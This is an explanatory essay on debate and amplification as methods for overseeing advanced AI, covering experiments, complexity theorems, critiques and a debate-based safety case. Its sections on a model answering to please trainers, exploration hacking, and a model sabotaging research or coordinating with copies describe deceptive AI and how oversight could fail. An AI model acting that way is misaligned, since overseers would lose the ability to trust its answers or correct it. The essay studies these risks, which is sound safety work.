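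In the debates, two players saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, three each. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest player could choose misleading ones. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. To win an image, the honest player had to beat every possible wrong digit, and it did so on 88.9% of the images. When the judge saw four pixels instead of six, accuracy was 48.2% with random pixels and 85.2% with debate.

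Requiring the dishonest player to name a digit in advance mattered a lot. Without this rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest player couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

The players were search programs that could consult the judge as often as they liked while planning their moves. The experiment therefore shows that nearly perfect play can help a judge that sees very little, but it doesn't show that training would produce such play. Pixels are also easier to trust than arguments because the players can't fake them.

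### Cross-examination

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates that people held in late 2019 about tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Dishonest debaters often made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them.

To remedy this, the researchers let each debater question a copy of the other, taken at the moment the other made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. This is easy with a language model, since developers can delete the later messages before asking the question. A dishonest debater then has to either settle all the details in advance, which gives the opponent a definite error to attack, or risk being caught in a contradiction.

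In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose solutions are exponentially long. Each copy has to answer as if it had written out such a solution, though nobody actually has to write one.

When the computation is short enough, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If it is correct, Alice wins.

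Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge has to read. They describe a computation as a circuit made of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. For example, an AND gate gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. They prove that the judge never needs to read more than

log(size) + 3

bits, where size is the number of gates and the logarithm is to base 2.

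In a debate over a circuit of 2^30 gates, Alice writes down the output of all 1,073,741,824 gates. Bob writes the number of the gate he disputes, which takes 30 bits. The judge reads those 30 bits and Alice's entries for that gate and its two inputs, a total of 33 bits, or about as much information as four typed letters.

The same trick works on the judge. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate, which might be too long for the judge to read. Alice then writes out every step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that everything debate can efficiently decide needs only O(log n) queries, where a query means reading one bit. In other words, doubling the length of the question adds at most a fixed number of bits to the judge's reading. They also prove a converse: any question that needs so few queries is one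 that debate can efficiently decide. (Strictly, the result is about PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows separate instructions for each length of question.)

For a question of a million bits, they put the minimum at around 20 queries if the answer depends on every bit. The upper bound can be higher. For instance, if computing the answer takes n³ gates, where n is the number of bits in the question, the upper bound is still only about 63 queries.

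These bounds limit what the judge reads but not the debaters' computing power. Real debaters would need a way to win honestly with the computing power they have.

### Human judgment as a black box

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) try to provide one in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They also change the theory by modeling human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions, rather than as a program with known code. For example, you can ask a lawyer whether a clause is ambiguous, but you can't inspect the code that produces the answer.

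This change matters because IP = PSPACE is false in general once a computation can consult a black box. Without black boxes, the theorem shows that a polynomial-time judge can verify any answer in PSPACE by questioning just one untrusted prover, with no second debater. The proof translates the whole computation into algebra and tests the resulting equations at random points. Here, that would mean asking the lawyer about things that lie mathematically "between" two clauses, which makes no sense.

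A result relativises if it remains true when everyone has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) confirms that the result that debate can settle any question in PSPACE relativises. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one step, and if that step depends on human judgment, the judge asks a human, who serves as the oracle. Any theorem about oversight that doesn't relativise may require far more detailed knowledge of how human judgment works than anyone has.

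In doubly-efficient debate, both the judge's work and the honest debater's work must be feasible. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which call for human judgment. Using cross-examination, the honest debater can win with roughly T log T steps of computation, or about 20 million steps for a million-step task, even if the other side has unlimited computing power. The number of questions put to a human doesn't grow with T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as a precise version of the idea that lying should be harder than refuting a lie.

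The main example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having lawyers read every contract a model writes during training would be far too expensive. Instead, the debaters predict what lawyers would say about each passage, and a real lawyer looks only at a passage the debaters dispute.

People don't always agree, so the paper also covers human answers that vary at random. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has been told to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice predicts that three quarters of readers would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

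If Bob accepts the estimate, he and Alice generate a random number together to decide which answer the review will use. Without this step, Alice could choose a convenient answer each time. A fair coin can easily land heads once, but if Alice chose heads 20 times in a row, a fair coin would match her less than one time in a million. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018.

When people's answers vary randomly, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, though taking the majority result of 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98%. The method also needs more human judgments, and their number grows with the square of K, which measures how much small changes in people's answers can affect the conclusion. If K is 10, changing the probability of every answer by one percentage point can change the probability of the conclusion by up to ten points. K can be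 as large as T, and the method saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

A constant number of human judgments can still be very large. With the constants printed in the paper, settling one dispute takes about 20 million when K is 1. A practical version would need far fewer.

### Arguments that don't depend on one detail

Doubly-efficient debate still requires someone to write out the whole computation. Suppose Alice supports a claim with 99 smaller claims, each of those with 99 more, and so on for five levels. The bottom level contains about 9.5 billion claims. Alice would have to write them all, even though cross-examination would let a human check just one of them.

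*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that avoids this when the argument doesn't depend too heavily on any small part. Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them meet that standard. If most of the 99 don't, then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers are bad, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a false claim.

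If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with ρ, which is 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers and 50 in the one with a bare majority. The protocol sets a maximum for ρ in advance.

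At each level, Bob picks a claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each claim, and Alice has to defend it. If her original answer was wrong, she gets caught with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With ρ equal to 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her. That is a lot of debates, but far fewer than 9.5 billion claims.

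The protocol covers the same problems as the earlier prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each individual question instead of on average. Honest play is also each debater's best choice, whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that the protocol is "instance-optimal", meaning that for a given argument of this kind, no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. Bob and the judge together need a number of judgments roughly proportional to ρ^d. To do substantially better, researchers would have to find arguments with lower sensitivity or assume something more about how people judge.

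Chen and colleagues show that one AI may be enough for some arguments of this type. If a conclusion would still hold if a small proportion of the human answers were wrong, a judge can spot-check the answers without a second debater. They consider this robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that any single mistake could reverse wouldn't mean much. They also doubt that real debates would meet the usual conditions, such as equally capable debaters, at least one of whom is truthful.

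### From theorems to trained models

All the theorems about doubly-efficient debate assume a procedure that both debaters know and whose steps a person can judge. Plenty of valuable work might fit this description, including contracts and literature reviews. The model can even invent its own plan, as long as it also gives an argument for the plan that people could check given enough time. For work like this, I think the theory gives good reason to hope that a shortage of human time needn't hold an aligned model back.

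That debate will let a weak judge settle very hard questions remains a hope, because the theorems assume perfect play or a prescribed honest strategy, and training may not produce either. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that oversight research should therefore centre on learning. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could go wrong. Both debaters become honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and one starts lying again and wins for a while. They also admit they have no solid argument that nearly perfect debaters would be nearly honest.

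The theorems also treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If lawyers reliably misread a certain kind of clause, an honest debater has to predict the misreading and reason from it, so the debate establishes what the procedure would conclude with the lawyers' mistakes included. The judge can deal with random disagreement by asking more people, but that doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error among the open problems for debate.

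Debate may also be uncompetitive because T counts the steps in a form that people can judge, and a model may reach the answer in far fewer. If the model needs a million steps and the version people can follow needs a trillion, an honest debater that has to write out the longer version does at least a million times as much work as the model needs to find the answer.

Some of the information in a model may be impossible to put in a form that people can follow. One example might be a network's forecast, based on shipping records, of 9 million containers at the port. Alice could write out every gate of the network's computation, and even if there were 2^50 gates, the judge would need to read only 53 bits to confirm that the output is 9 million. But the judge wants to know whether the forecast is any good, and this check would not show that.

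In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowing something through step-by-step reasoning, which debate is designed to check, and knowing it by generalising from data. They point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write down an argument in a reasonable time that would justify the same confidence to a layperson. An expert may rely on concepts that took years of experience to learn, and the same could be true of a network.

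Barnes and Christiano hoped that debaters could explain such concepts a little at a time, covering whichever parts the judge needed to examine. They came to think this was too optimistic, partly because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater has enough computing power to find. They argue that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify.

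In the earlier physics debates, videos clearly showed how a slinky behaves in a certain situation, but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues stopped using the question because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater could only say that the evidence pointed that way. The network's prediction about the port may also be correct without any debater being able to explain why. An unaligned AI could still buy the land, because it wouldn't have to convince a judge first.

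## The case that neither scheme can suffice alone

The port forecast may be typical of what large models know. In 2020, Christiano argued that models will learn many valuable things that neither amplification nor debate can bring out, and that people who do without this knowledge will lose to AI that uses it. Other critics raise an independent objection. They doubt that skilled work can be divided into pieces small enough for people to follow, as both schemes require.

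### Knowledge that training can't bring out

Developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may have to infer what she is thinking. Nobody can check that inference, and the model may not be able to put it into words. Christiano calls what Alice will say accessible information and what she is thinking inaccessible information.

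Information can become accessible in two ways. People can check a fact directly, using other accessible facts if they need them. A fact can also become accessible by transfer, when the simplest model that provides some accessible facts also provides that fact correctly. For example, a model might learn to predict the next day by simulating the physics of its surroundings, and the same simulation might still be right when it runs for a month. Information is accessible if it belongs to the smallest set closed under checking and transfer, and inaccessible otherwise. You can build this set by starting with what people can check, adding whatever transfers, using the additions to check more, and repeating until there is nothing new to add.

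Christiano doesn't know whether long-range predictions transfer in this way. He thinks Alice's thoughts probably don't, because a model can predict her words without describing her thoughts in English, and describing them would take additional machinery. One commenter added that people can't tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer, so even correct transfer is of little use unless they have some reason to trust it.

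Many everyday facts that are easy to check (accessible) have a counterpart that is harder to check (inaccessible). Checking what your bank statement says is easier than checking that the money is really yours to spend, and you can see what is on your computer screen without being able to see whether someone has broken into the computer. Similarly, a debate can establish that an argument convinces the judge without establishing that the argument is correct.

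Christiano is more worried about knowledge that resembles intuition than about scientific theories, which also describe things nobody can observe directly but are usually short enough for people to examine. A programmer who feels that some code will be hard to maintain may have no evidence except that similar feelings have usually been right. A large network could contain a great many such judgments.

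### Plans that people can't recognise

Christiano connects this to strategy-stealing. An unaligned AI might follow a plan, A, that leads to paperclips. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, people have an analogous plan, A*, that keeps them competitive and leads to human flourishing. But they also have to pick A* out from the other plans they could follow. If an AI can tell that A leads to paperclips but nobody can find out that A* leads to flourishing, the existence of A* doesn't help.

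Flexible influence was supposed to make this easier, because people would only need to know which plan would leave them in a good position next year. Christiano argues that knowing this also depends on inaccessible facts, such as which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether someone is manipulating them. Dai asked whether this was his earlier worry about users who fail to see that a resource is valuable. Christiano said it was similar, and that his earlier answer had relied on what users would prefer on reflection, which might also be inaccessible.

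Christiano expects that falling back on things people can measure would fail. He imagines a company run entirely on A/B tests, trying two versions of something on different customers and keeping whichever scores better. The company would use up whatever it didn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and its research would stop. Competitors could also exploit it by offering deals with a visible gain and a hidden cost. Christiano worries that humans who manage very advanced businesses by checkable measures would lose out just as quickly.

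One commenter suggested measuring a person's resources by how well, on average, they could achieve a wide range of goals. This avoids needing to know what the person ultimately wants. But the commenter acknowledged that this measure is also inaccessible, because it depends on what the person could do in situations that never arise.

If no AI could use inaccessible information either, people would miss some opportunities but would not fall behind. The danger arises because people need access to one particular quantity to be safe, how well things are going for them, whereas an unaligned AI can be dangerous if any long-term goal that rewards gaining influence is accessible. For example, a model trained to maximise its reward over 50 minutes might generalise to maximising reward over 50 years, and then use everything it knows about ports to do so.

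If there were a thousand possible long-term goals, each with an independent 1% chance of being accessible, the chance that the one people care about is accessible would be 1%, but the chance that at least one is accessible would be over 99.9%. Real goals wouldn't be independent, and someone would still have to build an AI that pursued an accessible one, deliberately or by accident. Christiano leaves open how likely that is.

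### Answering to please the trainer

It might seem that developers could simply train the model to say what it thinks about Alice. To explain why this is hard, Christiano compares three models:

- M answers questions whose answers are accessible, such as what Alice will say next.
- M* uses all of M's machinery and also translates M's picture of Alice's mind into honest English.
- BAD uses all of M's machinery too, but replaces every question with a different one: what answer would make the trainer happiest?

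Christiano calls BAD's approach the instrumental policy. Developers want M*. They can rule out M by rewarding plausible, consistent answers about Alice's feelings, which M doesn't give, but BAD gives such answers very well. The trainer's score is accessible by definition, so M can already predict it, and BAD needs only a short additional instruction to swap the questions, whereas M* needs a whole translation from M's internal states into English. BAD may therefore be much simpler, so a training method that favours simple models may find it first.

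A weak M wouldn't understand its trainers well enough for this to work, so M* might score higher. As M learns more about the world and its own training, BAD's score catches up. Christiano expects BAD to score at least as well as M* by the time they reach human level.

Adding more checks doesn't necessarily help. If the trainer asks about Alice's happiness in two ways and penalises contradictions, M* passes because both of its answers are true, while BAD passes because M can predict that a contradiction would score badly. BAD can take into account any check that affects the score. If the developers make no mistakes, both models get perfect scores, and the developers may have little control over which one they get.

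If they do make mistakes, BAD can get a higher reward. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model that predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. The true explanation is that Bob refuses it every third day, and today is one of those days. But the trainer finds it more convincing that Bob refuses ice cream when it's cold, so training rewards the false explanation.

BAD seems to waste computation, because it computes the truth and then computes what to say. A method that favoured fast models might therefore select M*. One commenter doubted that the saving would be large, since an honest model also has to select which true things are worth saying and how to phrase them. Christiano worried that simply replacing the preference for simple models with a preference for fast ones would make the results less competitive. He was somewhat more hopeful about using each model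 to help check the next one, and about understanding, even roughly, what a network computes internally. He and his colleagues later studied the problem of getting M* instead of BAD under the name eliciting latent knowledge, using a story about a diamond in a vault.

### Christiano's verdict and three replies

Amplification passes on what the human and the helpers produce. If a network has learned something that never appears in their answers, the distilled model won't learn it from them. Debate has a similar limit, because it rewards debaters for convincing a judge. Christiano concluded that neither scheme was very likely to be a scalable solution on its own.

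Christiano told Dai that he was trying to identify the hardest cases and had not become more pessimistic about amplification or about alignment overall. He knew of no other approach that made theoretical progress on inaccessible information, so he didn't see the problem as a reason to prefer a different one. He thought amplification could still make up for a model's advantages in speed, size and experience, and he considered it by far the best concrete strategy to develop further. But he saw a significant chance that the eventual solution would look completely different. He also described his argument as informal and thought someone might well find a flaw in it.

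Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the argument for his newsletter, suggested a possible flaw in it. Relying on what a human would say after thinking for a very long time already assumes that human reasoning transfers, meaning that it stays reliable well beyond the point where anyone has checked it. AI reasoning may well transfer in the same way. The main danger would then be that the AI applies good reasoning to the wrong goal, which is the ordinary problem of making AI try to do what its users want. This reply works better for conclusions that someone could reach by reasoning than for a network's equivalent of the programmer's feeling about the code, which came from trial and error.

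Alex Flint draws a broader conclusion in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020). He imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. Researchers there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it makes excellent predictions. They would also like to know why the planets move as they do, so they train the network to give short, plausible explanations. But since they don't know about gravity, they can only reward whatever sounds plausible to people who don't know about gravity. (The network may not know about it either. As one commenter pointed out, ancient astronomers made good predictions without Newton.)

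Flint takes this as an argument against black-box training in general, in which developers generate many candidates, score them from the outside and keep the best. Engineers design most things and can usually explain why the designs work. A chopstick factory, for example, doesn't make sticks of all shapes and send them to another department that returns only a score. Christiano replied that search was badly outperforming design in AI, though AI designers might eventually close the gap. Until they do, AI built without search would be uncompetitive. Another commenter noted that even if people understood every line of a learning program, it would become partly opaque once it had read a book.

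A later reviewer of Christiano's argument saw a more basic problem. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can use everything it knows to work out directly how to get more of them. An AI trained by imitative amplification has to predict what a human would come up with after thinking about the problem for a certain time, and one trained by debate has to work out what would convince a human judge. Even if this extra step never leads to bad answers, it reduces performance somewhat. In the port example, the imitating AI has to predict both land prices and what a person would think about them.

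The reviewer suspected that any method of unlocking inaccessible information would introduce a new weakness or reduce performance, because safety and performance inherently trade off. I find the detour plausible, but the review doesn't estimate its size, and a small one might not deter users. The detour may also be shorter when the model learns from ratings instead of by imitation, though the overseer still has to recognise good plans.

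### Skill that may not divide into pieces

The other objection would apply even if models had no hidden knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky used the term "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for the trees of people Christiano was then describing, in which each person worked for a single day and had no view of the whole.

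The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows rules for handling Chinese characters. By following them, he produces fluent answers in Chinese that he doesn't understand. Yudkowsky points out that if one of those answers orders a meal, the man can't make the order reflect his own tastes. In the same way, a tree of kind people might carry out a brilliant plan that none of them understands, and their kindness would have no effect on the plan.

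Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that uses information about how the error curves as the weights change. The people in the tree start out knowing arithmetic and are clever enough to learn algebra by the end of their day. Yudkowsky doesn't see how any number of them could invent the technique unless they mechanically ran a program that was itself an advanced AI. The program would then be doing the thinking, and someone would still have to align it.

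Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he argued that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever gets approval. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't optimise in these ways and combine them without introducing such optimisation. That requires most thinking to be decomposable, and he suggested testing this by experiment. He thought there was a good chance that people could learn to split up tasks like this one, and hoped for demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, he told a reader that the demonstrations had not materialised and that progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

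Yudkowsky also doubted that a model could imitate people well enough. It is harder to build a program whose play a scholar can't tell from that of the Go master Shusaku than to build one that beats him. AI that can imitate people perfectly might therefore arrive well after AI that is dangerous. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He planned to have a smarter overseer, with some insight into the model's thinking, catch any harmful side effects. But inaccessible information is a problem for this kind of overseer.

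Some human skills are hard to divide because people can't say how they do them. A good translator may sense that a sentence sounds wrong without knowing any rule it breaks. If each person in the tree sees only a word or two, nobody can use that sense. Christiano accepted that the tree would have to relearn such skills from scratch. He thought it would be enough if a large enough group of people who had never learned to translate could work out a good way to learn translation from the available data.

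Sudden insight raises a similar difficulty. Christiano suggested that the tree could imitate it by generating a huge number of possible solutions and checking each one. This works only if the checking is very secure, because such a large search may also turn up a false solution that fools the people checking it.

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered 10,000 dollars for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One possible reason he listed was that some important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a human but impossible to divide safely. Eric Langlois won 3,000 dollars for arguing that keeping each message short may prevent anyone from corrupting a single helper, but that the tree as a whole could probably still run any program someone encoded in a question. Short messages might also make such an attack harder to notice.

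In debate, the debaters themselves can look for a way to divide the question, but a suitable division has to exist. A judge who can't follow Hessian-free optimization needs some smaller point that they can understand and that settles the debate.

### Evidence from ordinary companies

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that anyone who has worked at a company knows that people are bad at dividing up problems. He called his post an uncharitable rant and said it conveyed his intuitions, not his considered opinion. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. Most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but their organisations often perform badly.

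One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who knows little about the law and needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. For centuries people have had good reason to solve this problem, but he doesn't think they have solved it. An overseer working with a model that knows more than she does is in much the same position as the owner.

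An engineer who agreed with Wentworth explained why his own teams of about ten people had succeeded. They talked constantly, so everyone understood much of what everyone else was doing. This was essential because the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed completely.

Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But people had to discover those divisions, and he thinks good new ones are hard to find. A general alignment method would have to divide whatever problems came up, and a single failure could spoil the result. If a task depends on 100 subproblems and each independently has a 99% chance of dividing well, all of them will divide well only 37% of the time.

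Dai, who was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, thought Wentworth relied too much on comparisons with human institutions. He argued that people in real companies have different interests and their time is expensive, while neither is true in HCH. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of around 20 people where hardly anyone played politics, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

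Another participant in the discussion gave an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. His housemates trusted one another, but they spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They eventually agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This saved a great deal of negotiation, because the difficulty had been finding out how much each activity mattered to everyone else, not stopping anyone from cheating.

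Dai answered that such laborious work isn't necessarily a problem when labour is free, as it is in HCH. A real system would need resources for it, but perhaps not many. Christiano had made a related point in his discussion with Yudkowsky's readers. Training runs only a few parts of the tree at a time and uses the distilled model for the rest, so an inefficient division of labour mostly means more rounds of training.

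Shah pointed out two other differences. Because one model fills every position, developers can work out an elaborate procedure once, without having to teach it to thousands of employees. And after 100 rounds in which each agent asks two subquestions, the model approximates an organisation of 2^100 agents, which is about 10^30 and far beyond human experience. Wentworth accepted the first point, but the second did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow and he saw no reason to expect the trend to reverse.

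How well people can divide up a problem may depend heavily on how much time each person gets. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could plausibly match one scientist working for a year. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, although they would have about 190 years between them. Someone with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and still have time to add to it, but ten minutes isn't enough to catch up. Shah said he would have been much more optimistic about an early experiment in passing problems from person to person if each participant had had half an hour instead of a few minutes.

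Larger pieces take more of a person's time, however. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano chose a day's work because training needs many examples, and developers couldn't collect enough if each one took a person a month.

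## The case for asking less than the full standard

If models know things that no overseer can find out, an aligned AI will sometimes lose to an unaligned one, but amplification and debate might still be worth using. People could prevent unaligned AI from competing, or use aligned AI only where its weaknesses do little harm. They could also use an early lead to build defences, so that losing some contests later would matter less.

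### Stopping rivals instead of matching them

Christiano himself points out that a large coalition doesn't have to copy what a minority does, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. Taylor's theorem describes only what people can secure without cooperating, and they may do better if they cooperate.

In one of his examples, about saving, an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of them to gaining long-run influence, while people devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI then accounts for about 9% of the resources devoted to long-run influence. People could catch up by consuming less, but a majority could also tax savings to take back the advantage.

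A law against training AI without an approved alignment method would work similarly. If nobody is allowed to build the unaligned model, the aligned one doesn't have to match it. The method's cost would still affect how tempting it is to break the law. Suppose a company could make an extra 100 million dollars by skipping the method, and inspectors catch half of the companies that do. The fine has to exceed 200 million to make cheating unprofitable. If skipping the method were worth only 10 million, a fine of just over 20 million would be enough. Research that narrows the gap between aligned and unaligned AI therefore makes such a law easier to enforce, even if it never closes the gap.

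By December 2026, binding rules of this kind were still only proposals in the US Congress. In September, President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Members of Congress had put forward three major bills on the most advanced AI, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, also promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

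But coordination may fail. A majority can stop only what it knows about, and one reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that an unaligned AI with few resources would have good reason to hide. It might also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. If that threat is credible, those who hold the other 99% of resources can't respond with the same threat. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem is.

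Unaligned AIs might also be better at coordinating than people. If their goals are easy to state precisely, they can agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together, while people have to set up institutions to govern whatever they own jointly. Christiano didn't expect this to be a big problem, because he thought people who want flexible influence already have adequate ways to govern joint property.

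### A debate-trained researcher in a sealed datacentre

Developers can also restrict what they use an AI for, so that it doesn't have to be right about everything. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what a company would have to show before using a debate-trained model in this way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

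They imagine an AI company using a model that is slightly better than people at AI research. One copy discusses ideas and plans with the company's researchers but can't run any code. Another copy runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection. The researchers send in a question, and the model can use the datacentre freely for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The researchers don't ask it questions that call for value judgments.

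Buhl and colleagues argue that this setting is low-stakes, meaning that a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Write D for the most damage a single decision could do and k for the number of decisions the model makes before the company retrains it. The stakes are low if D times k is small compared with everything at risk. If the company retrains the model on a perfect measure of quality, then over T decisions its total shortfall from an aligned model grows no faster than

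Dk√T.

The limit on the total shortfall grows in proportion to √T, so when the number of decisions, T, rises from 10,000 to a million, the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth of what it was. But if debate leaves the model wrong in a fraction ε of cases, the limit on the total gains a second term, DεT, which adds Dε to the limit on the average however large T becomes. Retraining can't remove errors that the judge doesn't notice.

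The company then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can.
2. Debaters who play this well rarely give wrong answers.
3. They don't become less accurate once the company puts them to work.
4. The errors that remain can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Engineers can see when the debaters' scores stop rising, but that doesn't show that the debaters are playing well. A model might be exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training never rewards them. For example, Bob might never raise a strong objection because he doesn't want people to learn about it. To rule this out, the company needs evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. One idea is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her score hardly drops, she was probably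 not holding back.

Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to get a reliable guarantee and called this a major gap. They were still optimistic, because checking whether a model is missing out on reward is better defined than checking whether it is scheming. They had only weak evidence that ordinary training could find such good play in a reasonable time.

To show that good play leads to right answers, the company would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as an imaginary procedure in which every possible argument and counterargument is written out and a judge considers every path through them. It would then have to argue that this procedure is nearly always right. The company can't compare debate's answers with the truth because it needs debate for questions where it doesn't know the truth.

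Buhl and colleagues base their proof on prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. They also need to assume that small changes in the probabilities fed into the procedure don't change its conclusion. They had no evidence for this assumption and left its place in the diagram blank. If the assumption fails, the protocol gives no answer, which is useless but not dangerous.

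The imaginary procedure could be wrong too. The judges might share a bias. An argument might use a word in different senses in different branches, without any judge seeing both. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument for them. Buhl and colleagues think this may be especially common in AI research, where a good researcher often can't prove that an experiment is worth running. A debate-trained model could therefore be weakest at choosing what to work on.

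The company keeps the model accurate by continuing to train it while using it. Debaters argue over every answer and every action in the datacentre, and the company updates the model after every k answers or actions. A model that was only pretending to be honest during its original training would therefore face the same pressure afterwards. The company checks the finished paper more thoroughly, by requiring it to pass several debates. A paper whose statements are all true but subtly misleading could still pass.

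Finally, Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it could. They work through the case in which the model is trying to sabotage the research, leaving aside whether it smuggles out malicious code or escapes. The risk then depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes 50, and the model performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1%. The model makes 10 errors on average, and if they are independent, the chance of 50 or more is far below one in a billion.

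But a model planning sabotage wouldn't make its errors independently. The average error rate would also be 1% if one run in 50 had 500 bad actions, half its total, and the others had none. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. It also needs the runs to be isolated from one another, which is why the company resets the datacentre. Even so, copies of the same model might predict one another well enough to coordinate without exchanging messages.

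Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Even if researchers filled the gaps, the model wouldn't meet the competitiveness standard, because it would be writing papers in a datacentre while an unaligned rival could be buying land.

An aligned model might not have to beat anyone in business or war if it can do useful alignment research. Buhl and colleagues suggest that early systems, used carefully, could do research that prevents later ones from causing a catastrophe. Debate would then only have to work for a model slightly better than people, and only until the research produced a better method.

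But research can have large consequences outside the datacentre. If the company uses a paper's method to align its next model, one subtle mistake in the paper could affect everything that model does. The final check on the paper therefore has to be much more reliable than the checks on individual actions.

The safety case will also expire. The continued training that keeps the model honest may make it more capable, so it would need fewer bad actions to do harm. The sketch dismisses the risk that the model manipulates its own training on the grounds that the model isn't extremely superhuman, but some of its successors will be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for alignment more generally because researchers usually design them to justify a system that has already been built. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use them to reduce risks throughout a system's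 life.

When a single error can be disastrous, correcting the model afterwards is too late, so the last two of the four claims fail. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the method by training the model on actions it is considering but hasn't taken, though they don't expect this to be enough on its own. They also think it plausible that judges will mostly miss minor errors and catch the serious ones, but are far from confident that the sketch will extend to high stakes.

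### Using a lead to build defences

A company that keeps its best model in a sealed datacentre is betting that the research will be finished before someone else's model becomes dangerous. If the company starts out ahead, it could improve its odds by using aligned AI to repair insecure software, prepare for engineered diseases and develop ways of detecting dangerous models. If a careless developer later built a more capable AI, that AI might not be able to do much harm. Aligned AI could then remain somewhat worse than unaligned AI without people losing control.

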